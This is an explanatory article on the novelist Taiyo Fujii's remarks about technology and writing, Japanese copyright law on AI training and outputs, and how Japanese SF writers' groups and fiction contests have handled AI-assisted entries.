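# Taiyo Fujii on generative AI, authorship and creative work

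## Who is Taiyo Fujii, and what has Fujii said about writing with machines?

Taiyo Fujii is a Japanese science fiction novelist and former software developer. He was born in 1971 on Amami Oshima, an island between Kyushu and Okinawa, and also worked in stage design, desktop publishing and exhibition graphics before becoming a novelist. He built and self-published his first novel, *Gene Mapper*, as an e-book in 2012. His second, *Orbital Cloud* (2014), won the Nihon SF Taisho and the Seiun Award, two of the main Japanese prizes in the genre. From 2015 to 2018 he chaired a professional association, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (SFWJ). SF Encyclopedia's *Fujii Taiyō* classes him chiefly as a writer of technothrillers and notes his interest in technicians who shut down abandoned apps or deal with old code that nobody maintains.

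Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing examples. During training, before anyone uses the model, developers use these examples to adjust its internal values. In a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, those values determine how probable the model rates each possible next word, and the program writes by choosing one word at a time based on those ratings. Tohoku University (2023), answering an audience's questions, explained that a rating can come close to 100 percent for a word that does not really fit the context, which helps explain why text can be fluent but wrong. Fujii has written both prose and program code for a living. The university said that the model learned from both in the same way, and that its training data included code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

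According to Waseda Weekly's *The future of AI and humans*, the public began to pay attention to generative AI at the end of 2022. Writers have since argued over whether such tools belong in the writing process, who counts as the author of the output, whether training on somebody's work requires consent or payment, and what will happen to writers' income. No statement by Fujii on any of these four questions from 2022 or later has turned up, so his position is unknown. He may well have made one, since a novelist with his background is an obvious person to ask. It would most likely be in a Japanese magazine, an event report or his own posts. SFWJ's 2023 statement on AI can't be taken as his view, because he had stepped down as chair five years earlier.

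Fujii continued to give interviews, and Amazing Stories' *SF Unbound Interviewed Taiyo Fujii on COVID-19* carries one from 2020 about the pandemic. His closest remarks on writing with machines are in two interviews from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and a 2013 short story about a program that rewrites a man's code.

### A novel written on a phone

Fujii is often said to have written his first novel on an iPhone, and his own account mostly supports this. In a 2015 Gizmodo interview, *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*, he said the idea came after the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011. He downloaded a dozen novel-writing apps and started. He had never tried to write a story and knew nothing about point of view or the rest of the craft, so he planned the book as he would have planned a first-person shooter, a video game that the player sees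 through one character's eyes.

After three chapters, Fujii showed the draft to a friend, who told him he was writing a hard-boiled techno-thriller. The remark made him realise that he was working in a tradition. He reread his favourite novels "with author's eye" and kept writing on his commute. The first draft took six months.

Fujii wanted his first novel to be an e-book that could handle traditional Japanese typesetting. EPUB 3.0, the format that supported it, was so new that no reading software for it had come out. So he built his own working environment to polish the text in. It combined WebKit, the engine that some web browsers use to display pages, with a packaging system in the programming language Ruby that rebuilt the book as he edited.

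Fujii's earlier use of software has only a weak connection to ChatGPT. The apps held his words and the Ruby code packaged them, but none of this software proposed a sentence. ChatGPT later supplied the chatbot's half of the dialogue in Rie Qudan's prize-winning novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, about 5 percent of the text according to The Japan Times (2025). A novelist can be comfortable with the first kind of tool and want nothing to do with the second. In a 2015 interview for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, which accompanied the English version of his 2013 story, Fujii described a way of working in which he makes the plan himself. He said that he designs the plot of a short story as carefully as that of a full-length novel, and that he had enjoyed thinking the way his narrator talks. Writers can now use a machine for both plotting and finding a voice, but in 2015 nobody had reason to ask Fujii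 whether he would.

### Sales, jobs and the case for technology

By the time Fujii finished a second draft, the e-book shop Rakuten Kobo had opened in Japan. *Gene Mapper* became a bestseller there, alongside books by Philip K. Dick and Arthur C. Clarke. Fujii told Gizmodo that he had been lucky because his was the only new title on the list. Amazon's Kindle shop opened in Japan three months later.

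Accounts of the novel's success differ slightly. Fujii said he submitted it for Best Kindle Book of the Year and won the fiction category, while according to the biographical note to Lightspeed's *Violation of the TrueNet Security Act*, it was the number one Kindle bestseller of 2012 on Amazon's Japanese site. A June 2015 profile in The Japan Times put sales of the self-published edition at more than 10,000 copies.

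Those sales led Hayakawa, one of the two Japanese publishers that specialise in the genre, to approach Fujii, who signed a contract to rewrite the book. The expanded version, *Gene Mapper – full build –*, came out in print and digital form in 2013, and an English translation followed in 2015. Fujii's route to a publisher was unusual. Fujii told Gizmodo that Hayakawa and its rival Tokyo Sogensha find new writers mainly through contests for short fiction and novels.

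Fujii said the Hayakawa contract made him a professional writer, although he had already sold thousands of copies without a publisher. He gave no price, royalty rate or earnings, so we can't work out his income from the 10,000 copies. His success with one new technology is also weak evidence of how he would judge the next. He said it helped him in 2012 that the new shops had very little new fiction to sell. Software that writes fiction cheaply would presumably have the opposite effect, by adding to the number of new titles competing for the same readers.

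The interviewer also asked Fujii whether technology could deliver a better future. He first answered "Yes!" and then explained why, using his family's experience. He and his wife had their son through in vitro fertilisation, a technique that had terrified him and his classmates when they saw a picture of it at school thirty years earlier. A sonogram showed that the baby was breech, so the couple chose a Caesarean section, and when his wife began to bleed, a surgeon stopped the bleeding with a stent. Fujii thought that he would have been childless if he had been an adult in the early 1970s, and a widower in the 1980s. He acknowledged that technology "can kill, eliminate jobs", but still believed that on the whole it makes tomorrow better than today.

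This argument is hard to fault when applied to medicine, but it applies poorly to writers' income. In the hospital, the people who took the risk also got the benefit, but when a technology removes jobs, one group can bear the losses while another gets the gains. Fujii ended his answer by wishing for a world in which "we can all experience the bounty of technology", and the word "all" suggests that he cared about who gets what. He did not say how this might happen, and the interviewer moved on.

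His optimism also had conditions. Asked in 2015 about the genetically modified crops in *Gene Mapper*, he criticised a laboratory method that used genetic engineering to find the useful DNA and then bred the plants by ordinary crossing, so that some people would still call the result organic. Fujii thought this was more dangerous than direct modification because crossing could bring mutations outside the target. He considered genetic modification the better way to grow food if the developers knew which DNA they were changing. He therefore preferred the technique whose effects its users could specify in advance. His comments about crops don't establish whether he would apply the same standard to language models.

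### "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act"

Two years before those interviews, Fujii published a story in which a machine takes over a person's work. According to SF Encyclopedia, it appeared in *S-F Magazine* in 2013 as "Collaboration". Lightspeed published Jim Hubbert's English translation under the new title in July 2015. The opinions in the story are its characters', not necessarily Fujii's.

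The setting is Tokyo in December 2037. Twenty years earlier, in an event called the Lockout, the search engines' recovery software wiped every computer it could reach and locked humanity out of the Internet. A closed network, TrueNet, has taken its place. The narrator, Minami Takasawa, is over forty. The Lockout ended his career as a programmer, and he never learned the quantum algorithms that came afterwards. He now works nights at a company's security desk, looking for "zombies", abandoned Internet services that still try to carry out their old tasks. A computer system lists them and drafts the notices to the server administrators. The law requires a person to approve each address on the list, and Minami has never understood why, since no zombie could get past TrueNet's defences.

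One night his own program turns up on the list. SocialPay was his graduation project, a service that let a few hundred people make small payments with a mixture of discount coupons and cash. He takes it off the list because, if somebody is going to shut it down, he wants to do it himself. At home he gets into the old server, with a dead MacBook under his virtual keyboard because only his fingers remember the commands. His commands are still in the main routine, but they are now surrounded by long stretches of material he cannot read, which he takes for vandalism. The pointlessness angers him, and he tells the absent culprit, "If you're going to screw around, do it for a reason," but he does not complain that nobody asked him.

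Chen, a brilliant younger colleague, recognises the strange passages as quantum algorithms, written for some reason in the outdated web language PHP, and tells Minami to look at the revision history. The version number has passed 3.8 billion and rises by 1,500 in about five seconds. Whoever is making the changes is using Minami's own login name, TigersEye, and is connected from the address that Minami's computer displayed on the day of the Lockout.

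Minami works out from the volume of edits that the editor is not a person. It is the recovery program, which never stopped running. The program uses an evolutionary algorithm, producing variants of the code, testing them and keeping the ones that do better. Some of its changes are expert, with tidier variable names and no redundancies, while others are bloated and aimless. None of them can succeed, because the payment service that SocialPay is trying to reach has not existed for years.

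Minami knows this, but the program lacks this information. He gives it a new goal by entering the addresses of payment services on TrueNet and adding a short script to redirect the traffic. He assumes it will fail, but it connects almost at once because its billions of attempts had already produced the quantum code that TrueNet requires.

Connecting an old service to TrueNet is a crime, and by the next morning the police have come for Minami. Chen, who turns out to be a leader of the underground group Anonymous, has arranged for them to arrest another man instead. Chen wants to release the recovery program onto TrueNet and have Minami guide it. "We fixed SocialPay, you and me," he says. Minami protests that it is only a program making random revisions, then notices that he has called it "they". He wonders what would happen if such programs got into the real economy, and whether it is his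 job to care. He agrees because he wants to feel that collaboration again.

The story leaves open who wrote the working version of SocialPay. Minami wrote the original, but the recovery program made nearly four billion revisions under his name, and the finished code contains a great deal that he could not explain. His last contribution was tiny, and it depended on a fact about the world that was not in the code. The story could support the view that authorship belongs to the person who sets the goal, or the view that Minami has become little more than the name on the login. Fujii's characters never argue about this, because Minami is too pleased that the program runs.

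This applies only partly to novels. The recovery program improves SocialPay because it can test whether the payment service responds. Tohoku University drew a similar distinction in 2023, when asked whether language models could improve by playing against themselves, as the Go program AlphaGo had. It answered that a game is a closed world with a clear winner, while the quality of a sentence depends on human judgement and is hard to quantify. Code is closer to Go in this respect because a computer can run it and check whether it works, but someone would still have to read the drafts of a novel to judge them, even if there were four billion.

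The story does not address the dispute over AI training either. The recovery program changes one man's code, on his server, without his permission. A language model learns from a vast number of other people's works and usually leaves the originals unchanged. Japanese law permits much of this under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the legal scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno examines in detail in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Fujii comes closest to the question when he recalls re-reading his favourite novels to learn how to write one. Defenders of AI training often liken it to this sort of reading, while opponents reply that one person with a shelf of books is not comparable to a company that copies millions of them. Fujii was only describing how he learned, so his recollection does not show that he supports either side.

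Fujii said in the Lightspeed interview that the story began when he found that his fingers still remembered the password of his old web server. He started to picture an ordinary engineer running his own program again after decades. The buried Internet under TrueNet also drew on his life. He once had an account on a Japanese social network, and his old persona was gone after Twitter took over the service.

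The interviewer, Robyn Lupo, then remarked on how old and obsolete Minami feels before his renewal at the end, and asked whether Fujii had been tempted to write something grittier. Fujii replied that he had added some grit as a storyteller, and "at the same time I was Minami". He said he had cheered for the coming world to be exciting.

This is the strongest link between Fujii's own views and the story, and it concerns Minami's mood. It shows that in 2015 Fujii could share a programmer's delight at seeing dead code revived in a form its maker no longer understood. Fujii is both a programmer and a novelist. Unlike most novelists, programmers are used to other people altering their work, and on shared projects they count on it. Readers disagree about the tone of his fiction. SF Encyclopedia finds a "cynical application" of cyberpunk's conventions in it, while the Gizmodo interviewer singled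 out *Gene Mapper* for its optimism. "Collaboration" gives some support to both readings, since Minami is happy to join a partnership that begins with an innocent man's arrest and serves the plans of somebody who wants power.

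## What does Japanese law allow, and what have SF writers asked for?

Japanese copyright covers copying a book but not reading or remembering it, so Fujii needed nobody's permission to reread his favourite novels when he was learning how to write one. A developer has to copy a novel before a model can train on it, and without an exception in the law would need the copyright owner's consent for every book.

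Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act provides that exception. The main official guide to how the Act applies to generative AI is *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), called the General Understanding in English. A legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council (文化審議会), a government advisory body, wrote it because Japanese courts had decided few cases on the subject. It does not bind those courts. Ueno sat on the subcommittee and knows its arguments firsthand, but he is not neutral, having promoted Japan as a "Paradise for Machine learning" for years.

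### Training on a thousand novels

Suppose a developer copies a thousand novels onto a server in Japan and trains a general language model on them. (If the server were abroad, another country's law might apply.) Article 30-4 lets people use a work, as far as necessary, when they do not aim to "personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Enjoyment here means satisfying an intellectual or emotional want by reading, watching or listening. The Act gives data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, and the subcommittee treated AI training as data analysis. In this example, the developer uses the novels to learn which words tend to follow which, and nobody reads them for the story.

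The exception rests on the reasoning that people pay for a novel to enjoy it, so a company that only extracts patterns from the text does not normally deprive the author of a paying reader. The same reasoning allows an engineer to copy a painting while developing a printer. Japan introduced its first version of the rule in 2009, which Ueno says was before any other country, and widened it in 2018. The reasoning was easier to accept when the analysis produced search results or statistics than it is now that the product can write fiction.

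The exception in Article 30-4 covers commercial developers. The Cultural Council's subcommittee concluded that an author's stated objection would not be enough to take a book outside the exception. The number of novels used does not count against the developer either, because this kind of training needs a great deal of data.

However, Article 30-4 does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The subcommittee would decide this by asking whether the copying competes with the owner's current market for the work or blocks a future one. Its clearest example is a database that somebody already sells for data analysis. If a publisher made a creative selection of novels and sold it as a training dataset, a developer who copied the dataset without paying would probably break the law. Ueno points out that the claim would concern the copyright in the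 database, so it would not help the author of a single novel inside it.

The law is less clear on pirated books. The subcommittee told developers to avoid sites that they know carry pirated copies, but it did not conclude that training on such copies is always illegal. It warned that a developer who knowingly trains on them is more likely to be liable if the model later produces infringing text.

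### Tuning a model on one novelist

The developer now copies ten books by one novelist and uses them to tune a second model, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. The developer wants the model to reproduce that writer's expression.

The developer is still analysing data, but also wants people to enjoy the novelist's own expression in the output. In the subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 does not apply if any purpose of the copying is enjoyment. The developer therefore needs permission to copy the ten books, unless another exception applies, such as the one for private use at home. Because the test concerns the purpose at the time of copying, the developer can infringe before anyone has used the model.

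A developer might deny having had any such purpose. The subcommittee thought that an occasional output resembling a training text would not normally prove that purpose, but that "remarkably" frequent ones could count as evidence of it. Ueno pressed for the word "remarkably" because he feared that without it companies would feel they had to prevent frequent resemblances before they could rely on Article 30-4.

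Some scholars reject the subcommittee's approach. They argue that the Act lists data analysis as non-enjoyment use, so all data analysis must qualify. One of them, Yasuyuki Echi, also argues that training aimed at a single creator may unreasonably harm that creator's future sales. Under his reading, the novelist could still win on that ground.

If the novelist wins, a court could award damages or order the developer to stop. It would not usually order the destruction of a trained model, because the subcommittee did not regard most models as copies of the works they trained on. The second model might be an exception, because a court could treat it as a copy if it were very likely to produce text similar to the ten books.

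The developer might instead want only the novelist's style, such as short chapters, dry humour and engineers as heroes. Copyright protects an author's particular expression but not ideas, and style in this general sense is an idea. If one writer could own a style, other writers would have less freedom of expression and readers would probably get fewer books. Tuning a model for style alone can therefore remain within Article 30-4, even when the developer copies the same ten books.

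Style and creative expression are hard to separate in practice. The subcommittee recognised that a small group of works by one creator may share both. For example, a novelist might describe a recurring character in much the same words in every book. A developer who set out to reproduce those descriptions could not defend doing so by claiming to copy only style.

An AI model could draw readers away from a writer without copying the writer's expression. The prevailing view on the subcommittee was that such a loss does not trigger the exception for unreasonable harm. There were "a certain number" of opposing opinions, and Ueno reports that this was the only dispute in which the cautious members got their view into the main text instead of a footnote. He agrees with the prevailing view. He argues that developers may take a program apart to learn how it works, even if they then write a competing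 program that costs the original's owner money. He also fears that a stricter rule would discourage the development of specialised AI models.

His best argument is that the law refers to the interests of a copyright owner, and nobody owns the copyright in a style. But this leaves novelists with little protection against cheap imitation. The subcommittee left open the possibility of a claim under general civil law when someone wrongfully harms another person's business or personal interests.

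### Outputs and ownership

An output can infringe copyright even if the AI was trained lawfully. The tests for infringement are the same as for a book written without AI. The first is similarity, which means that the essential features of the earlier work's expression are directly recognisable in the new one. The second is reliance, which means that the new text derives from the earlier work rather than matching it by coincidence.

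A user might ask the general model for a story set on a space station and get a page very close to one in a published novel. If the user knew the novel and was trying to reproduce its expression, there is reliance. If the user had never heard of the novel but it was among the thousand training texts, the subcommittee would still normally presume reliance. If the user didn't know the novel and it wasn't among the training texts, the match is a coincidence and the user has not infringed.

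People can therefore infringe the copyright in a book they don't know exists. They may be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the system has a filter or other safeguard that prevents it from reproducing its training texts. A user who was not at fault would not have to pay damages or face criminal punishment, but a court could still order them to stop using the page and perhaps to pay the equivalent of a licence fee. The developer may also be liable, especially if the model often produces infringing text and the developer knew this was likely but took no precautions.

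Under Japanese law the author is the person who creates the work, so a machine cannot be one. A user owns the copyright in an AI-generated story only if they contribute creatively to its expression. A prompt that contains only ideas is not enough, however long it is, but detailed instructions about the expression can help. Generating a hundred versions or picking the best one does not count by itself, but repeatedly checking the output and revising the instructions might.

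A novelist who creatively rewrites an AI draft would normally own copyright in the rewritten parts, and the rest has to be assessed separately. Including chatbot text doesn't affect the novelist's rights in what they wrote unaided. In Rie Qudan's novel, any doubt about copyright would concern only the lines the chatbot generated.

According to Tamura (田村) in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (2025), no Japanese dispute over copyright in AI output had been reported by June 2025. In the closest precedent he discusses, the Kochi District Court remarked in 1984 that a breeder who used crossing and special care to produce a bird with a beautiful long tail had not created a copyright work. A court could likewise deny copyright to a user who gets a good story out of a model with vague prompts, despite the user's skill and effort.

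### The SFWJ statement of October 2023

SFWJ issued its statement on 14 October 2023, five months before the General Understanding. Fujii was no longer its chair by then. According to a summary on the Japanese wiki site atwiki, the association welcomed creative uses of AI that do not infringe anyone's rights. It thought suitable use could help people create, and said it had assisted AI development by providing data from its members' field and publicising the work. It also wanted to protect people's right to make AI, use it and enjoy what it produces.

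The association mainly objected that nobody could yet show how particular training data had contributed to a particular output, so users might infringe copyright without meaning to. Until developers solved this technical problem, SFWJ wanted people to treat generative AI more cautiously than other creative tools, in translation, performance, editing, criticism and publishing as well as in writing.

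SFWJ read Article 30-4 as requiring permission when someone uses a work intending to enjoy the essential features of its expression. It added that use without that intent might also need permission if it unreasonably harmed the copyright owner. The subcommittee later adopted much the same reading, so on this point the SF writers were asking people to take the law's existing limits seriously.

SFWJ then said that users should understand the technology's limits and check that an output infringes nobody's rights before publishing it, and that operators of AI services should help build systems that protect authors' rights and dignity. It asked lawmakers and officials in every country to consider protecting the creative industries, and warned them about price dumping with AI as the excuse, training on unpublished work and worse contract terms. It asked developers and researchers to fix the underlying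 technical problem, and promised to work with similar organizations abroad.

The request to users is the hardest to meet. A novelist can search for a suspicious sentence, but cannot compare a draft with every book in a training set whose contents are secret. The presumption of reliance makes SFWJ's technical complaint more pressing, because users may be held responsible for copying a source that the software cannot identify.

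Copyright law offers little help with the economic warnings, because a publisher that halves its fees on the grounds that a machine could write the draft has not copied anything. The subcommittee thought a scheme to compensate creators for training would be hard to justify within copyright law, because Article 30-4 is based on the assumption that training does not normally harm authors' protected interests. It suggested looking for ways to pay creators through the market instead. The wording of Article 30-4 does not distinguish between published and unpublished work, and the subcommittee left authors' moral rights, which are separate from their economic rights, for later discussion.

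Other writers wanted more. In its 2023 letter to AI companies, the US Authors Guild demanded permission and payment for the use of authors' work, and two Japanese screenwriters' associations asked whether free commercial training under Article 30-4 was not grossly unfair to all creators. The summary of SFWJ's statement contains no general demand for consent or payment. Kaguya, a small Japanese SF label, came closer to such a demand in *AIの使用について* (June 2023). It hoped that everyone who works on fiction would be fairly paid and credited and would not unfairly lose work, and it argued that Article 30-4 did not settle the ethical debate.

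### Publishers and the proposed transparency code

Publishers have complained most forcefully about outputs. On 31 October 2025, according to the pop-culture site Otaku Mantra, 17 publishers including Kadokawa and Kodansha issued a joint statement with two associations of cartoonists and animators. They objected that OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 could use their works unless the owners opted out. Essential Japan's *Japan’s top anime and manga publishers issue joint statement on Gen AI* lists the literary publisher Shinchosha among the signatories and reports that the group wanted to balance the use of works with their protection. CODA, a trade body for Japanese content companies, likewise complained of images and videos identical or very similar to Japanese works in its *Statement on the Current State of Copyright Infringement by Generative AI Services*.

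Their case is stronger against these outputs than against training. Article 30-4 gives owners no general right to refuse training, so even an opt-out offers them something the Act does not. But a company generally needs the owner's permission before it shows the public a recognisable copy of a character, and failing to opt out does not count as permission.

The government has since concentrated on disclosure. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) reported in *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026) that it was drafting a "principle code" on intellectual property and transparency in AI. A government study group, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), discussed the draft that April and received submissions from newspaper, content and software groups. Japan had already passed an AI Act in 2025, which the Cabinet Office describes as a framework for promoting AI research and use. The annual intellectual property plan of June 2026 also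 set up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, according to Sekiguchi's *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (2026).

Collective enforcement could help novelists considerably, because few can afford to sue an AI company alone. A transparency code might help them find out whether a model was trained on their books. But the code alone would not meet SFWJ's main technical request, because a list of sources does not show which ones shaped a given paragraph.

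### What creators fear, and what they earn

The largest Japanese survey from this period was run online by the Japanese association of arts workers from 8 to 28 May 2023 and received 26,891 responses, according to atwiki. Of these, 58.5 percent were worried that AI would reduce their work, 16.4 percent were not, and 25.1 percent did not know. Far more, 93.8 percent, were anxious about infringement and similar harms. The survey was open to all creative trades, and people who were already alarmed had more reason to answer, so the results don't show what share of novelists felt the same way. The survey measured fears, so it also doesn't show how many novelists had lost money.

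Surveys abroad give slightly more direct evidence about income. A 2022 Authors Guild survey of more than 5,700 full-time American authors found average writing-related earnings of $23,330, and the Guild said writers' incomes had fallen by 40 percent over the previous decade. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so a later fall in Japanese novelists' earnings would not by itself show that AI was the cause. In a survey published by the British Society of Authors in April 2024, a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators reported losing work to AI. This is relevant to SFWJ because its members include translators and artists.

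AI-written fiction does not necessarily replace a sale. In *生成 AI による創作で「文化」が変わる*, a 2026 essay for the Tokyo Foundation, Fujita (藤田) argues that the more important change is private creation, in which people turn memories, fantasies or lives they did not choose into stories for themselves or a few others. Many of those stories would never have been commissioned from a professional, but making them could still take up time that people would otherwise have spent reading novels.

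## How do other Japanese SF writers and contests treat AI-assisted fiction?

Japanese science fiction had a prize open to stories made with AI nine years before ChatGPT came out. Kamome Ashizawa, a data analyst, was the first to win an award there with AI's help. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, he published a worked example of how to write fiction with it. Other SF writers were only beginning to discuss the subject. The February 2023 issue of Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* had a feature on how much distance to keep from AI, including a four-page article on AI fiction in practice.

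### Ashizawa's method

In *ChatGPTで「なろう小説」を書こう!*, Ashizawa (葦沢) used ChatGPT to make an isekai story, a popular kind of light novel in which someone from ordinary Japan ends up in a fantasy world. ChatGPT gave worse answers in Japanese at the time, so he wrote his questions in Japanese, put them into English with a translation program and corrected the mistakes.

Ashizawa began by asking ChatGPT what isekai stories are usually like, so that the model could draw on the answer later. Then he asked for five ideas and took the second, in which an office worker dies and comes back as a dragon. ChatGPT named him Akira Sato and gave him a lonely life in a small Tokyo apartment. Ashizawa asked what other roles the story needed and had the model invent a character for each, including a villain, a mentor and a joking fairy. When he asked how a three-act structure works, ChatGPT fitted the dragon's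 story to it without being told to.

He asked for prose only after that, requesting about 400 words at a time, roughly what one answer could hold. He specified a first-person narrator, plenty of comic dialogue and description that reflected the characters' feelings. Without such instructions the model tended to write in the third person, which he thought was one reason people found its fiction dull. He thought readers of a web-fiction site would not have taken the resulting scene for AI writing. But longer stories drifted from their plots, so he suggested asking for a summary and pasting it into a new chat with the plot and character notes, though he had not tested this.

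All of this describes ChatGPT as it was in February 2023. Ashizawa expected the method to look old within six months and thought people would soon be able to ask for a novel and get a decent one.

In Ashizawa's example, ChatGPT came up with the idea, characters, plot and sentences, while he chose among them and gave directions. He told readers they didn't have to hand over so much, and that someone who struggled to come up with ideas could use the model just for that. How much a writer hands over affects copyright, since Ashizawa's strongest claim would be to the parts he creatively rewrote.

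Ashizawa advises writers to keep their chat logs and save the model's text before revising it, because after several rounds of generating and correcting, it becomes hard to tell which sentences are the writer's and which are the model's. If a passage turns out to match another person's book, he wants a third party to be able to judge whether the writer copied it, the model produced it or the match is a coincidence.

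A saved draft is good evidence of what the writer changed, since anyone can compare it with the finished story. It is much weaker evidence that the writer did everything else, because a log from one account can't rule out the use of a second account or a different model, and a dishonest writer could retype generated text and call it a first draft. The log also doesn't show where the model got a sentence, which was SFWJ's complaint in October 2023. In a copyright dispute, it could even hurt an honest writer by confirming that the disputed passage came from a model trained on the other party's book.

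Ashizawa also asked writers to state in a story's blurb which tool they used and how, and not to paste other people's fiction into ChatGPT. He warned them against swamping contests with entries, because the cost of reading them all might prevent the next contest. He admitted he was in no position to be strict about this.

### The Hoshi Award

Ashizawa entered about a hundred stories in a single contest, the Hoshi Shinichi Award, after producing them in roughly three weeks. According to Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, he wrote most of the winning story himself with a little AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. His prize was therefore poor evidence that a program could write a winning story in 2022, and the hundred that did not win were, if anything, evidence against it. Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Deepens Over Japan ChatGPT Literature Award Win*, relaying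 a Mainichi newspaper interview from March 2023, reported that he wrote all his fiction with ChatGPT. That can't be true of his contest entries, because he won in early 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November.

The newspaper company Nikkei set up the award in 2013, with help from SFWJ and other groups, in memory of Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote more than a thousand very short stories. It admitted non-human entrants from the start. In 2014 Hoshi's daughter Marina extended the invitation to "space aliens and animals", according to Mail & Guardian's *If Dan Brown can write, so can robots* (2014). The judges were not to know who or what had written an entry until they had picked a winner. A team that included the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara entered a computer-generated story, according to Dentsu-ho's 2016 report on the AI Novel Creation Project. Matsubara was on the award's final jury ten years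 later.

For the thirteenth contest, which took entries from July to October 2025, Nikkei again accepted work by AI, as long as it could contact a guardian or agent. Stories had to be unpublished and, in the general division, no longer than 10,000 Japanese characters. Each entrant could submit only one story, so nobody could repeat Ashizawa's experiment under a single name. Nikkei could take back a prize if a story turned out to infringe copyright, even by accident.

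Entrants who used generative AI had to follow additional terms. Ashizawa drafted the first version for the eleventh contest, when GPT-4 was spreading, and was well suited to the task because he or she knew especially well how the contest could be overloaded. Marina Hoshi believes that no other prize in the world had such terms at the time. Her account is in Nikkei's *トピックス* (2026).

The results came out in February 2026. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports 2,107 entries, 450 more than the year before. The organisers recognised 491 of them as partly created with AI, up from 93. That increase of 398 accounts for most of the extra entries, while the number without recognised AI use rose only from 1,564 to 1,616. Some regular entrants may have started using AI, so the figures don't show that it brought in 398 new people.

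Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, in different ways. One of them, Shamizui, won the Grand Prix and its million yen for "Genome Tower", about a virus researcher trying to save a beloved wife. According to Yu, Shamizui's disclosed use was apparently limited to inventing the name of a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started from material that ChatGPT had written, then fixed its confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added the gene-editing content. En Shijima said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing".

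The official count does not distinguish between the three, and it may include a writer who used no generated prose. The organisers classed a 2025 winner, Toh Katagiri's "The Last Painter", as AI-assisted, but another finalist recalled Katagiri telling the group that every sentence was Katagiri's own. Only Takinouchi's and Shijima's stories offer much evidence of what models could contribute to winning prose by late 2025, and the model's output for Takinouchi's story needed a good deal of correction.

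### Promises and records

In June 2023, Kaguya had warned against this kind of counting, arguing that a useful discussion of "fiction involving AI" had to consider which tool a writer had used and for what, rather than treat AI use as all or nothing. Its third SF contest therefore allowed generative AI, but a person had to play the main part in the writing, keep control of the whole work, select from whatever text the AI produced, and substantially add to and alter it.

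Kaguya wanted the entrant to own the copyright, receive any benefits from winning and answer for the story's contents. It also hoped to send Japanese SF abroad, and knew that what was legal in Japan might not be legal elsewhere. It relied on entrants' consciences for enforcement. It called the terms a stopgap and asked for patience with honest mistakes, because it feared that the harshest demands would fall on small firms and individuals, who are easier to pressure than large companies.

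By 2026 Kaguya's parent company, VG+, was helping with a contest in which an Institute of Science Tokyo research project invited stories about daily life on the Moon. According to VG+'s *「月の暮らしコンテスト」* (2026), adults could use generative AI at their own risk but had to keep records of how they used it. The organisers could ask for the records during judging and disqualify anyone who failed to produce them or explained them badly. Entrants in the junior division could not use AI at all. The organisers promised not to train generative AI on the entries or use them to make other fiction.

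The 2026 terms require the story to be the entrant's own but no longer specify how much of it a person must write. They are easier to apply than Kaguya's earlier rule because nobody has to decide how much alteration is "substantial". But they are harder on an entrant who admits to using AI and has carelessly lost the logs than on one who lies about using it. The entrant who lies has no records to hand over, and the judges would first need a reason to be suspicious.

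The novelist Ran Satomi judged a Kanazawa University contest whose rules did not mention AI. In his judge's comments that October, *小説部門：講評* (Satomi (里見), 2025), he wrote that very few prizes appeared to allow AI. He considered entries made with it a grey area and raised them while discussing how people might cheat. He accepted that judges could not catch everyone and chose to trust the young entrants. He also thought that using AI to write might soon be normal, or might already be normal without his knowing.

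The publisher AlphaPolis gave both the Grand Prize and the readers' prize in its fantasy contest to a story that turned out to be mostly AI-generated. According to Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*, AlphaPolis then updated its guidelines to ban such works and cancelled the planned book and manga. A ban announced in advance would have been fairer to everyone, including the writers who came second. By contrast, *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing* (2026) describes a prize founded in 2022 specifically for short pieces and poems written with a Japanese program called AI Noberisuto.

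### More manuscripts than anyone can read

Swamped contests, which Ashizawa had worried about, became a practical problem in 2026. Hayakawa's fourteenth SF contest closed at the end of March with 1,012 entries, compared with about 400 in a normal year. According to the Korean site iNews24 (2026), which summarised a Nikkei article, someone at the publisher guessed that at least two or three entries in ten involved generative AI. In suspicious manuscripts, blank lines separate the paragraphs at first, but later they disappear and the style suddenly becomes smoother.

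That is weak evidence about any single manuscript, since a writer might have changed software or revised the second half more carefully. The guess of two or three in ten is more plausible as an overall estimate, because the Hoshi Award's recognised share was 23 percent. But that share of 1,012 entries is only 200 to 300 stories, and Hayakawa received about 600 more than usual, so either the true share is well above the guess or something else also brought in entries.

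Contests in other genres also received more entries. Entries rose by 60 percent to 731 for Takarajimasha's mystery prize, by 40 percent for Kadokawa's light-novel prize and by 30 percent for Shinchosha's newcomer prize. Critics, new writers and editors usually screen entries in up to three rounds before well-known authors choose the winner, so the extra manuscripts could cost a publisher several million yen a year. According to the Nikkei article, which the Kobe Shimbun reprinted on 24 August 2026, open prizes for new writers might not survive.

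This would matter a great deal in SF, because new writers usually enter the field through contests and a beginner in 2026 cannot count on repeating Fujii's success with an e-book.

Neil Clarke, who edits the American SF magazine *Clarkesworld*, had faced the same problem in February 2023, when he stopped taking submissions after receiving 512 AI-written stories in 20 days. Asia Business Daily reported that he found them fairly easy to recognise because they were worse than human work, but feared that good newcomers would be lost among them. Three years later, Hayakawa's staff were looking at blank lines. Better models make Clarke's fear about newcomers more serious, since a reader can reject an obviously bad story on the first page but may have to finish a competent one.

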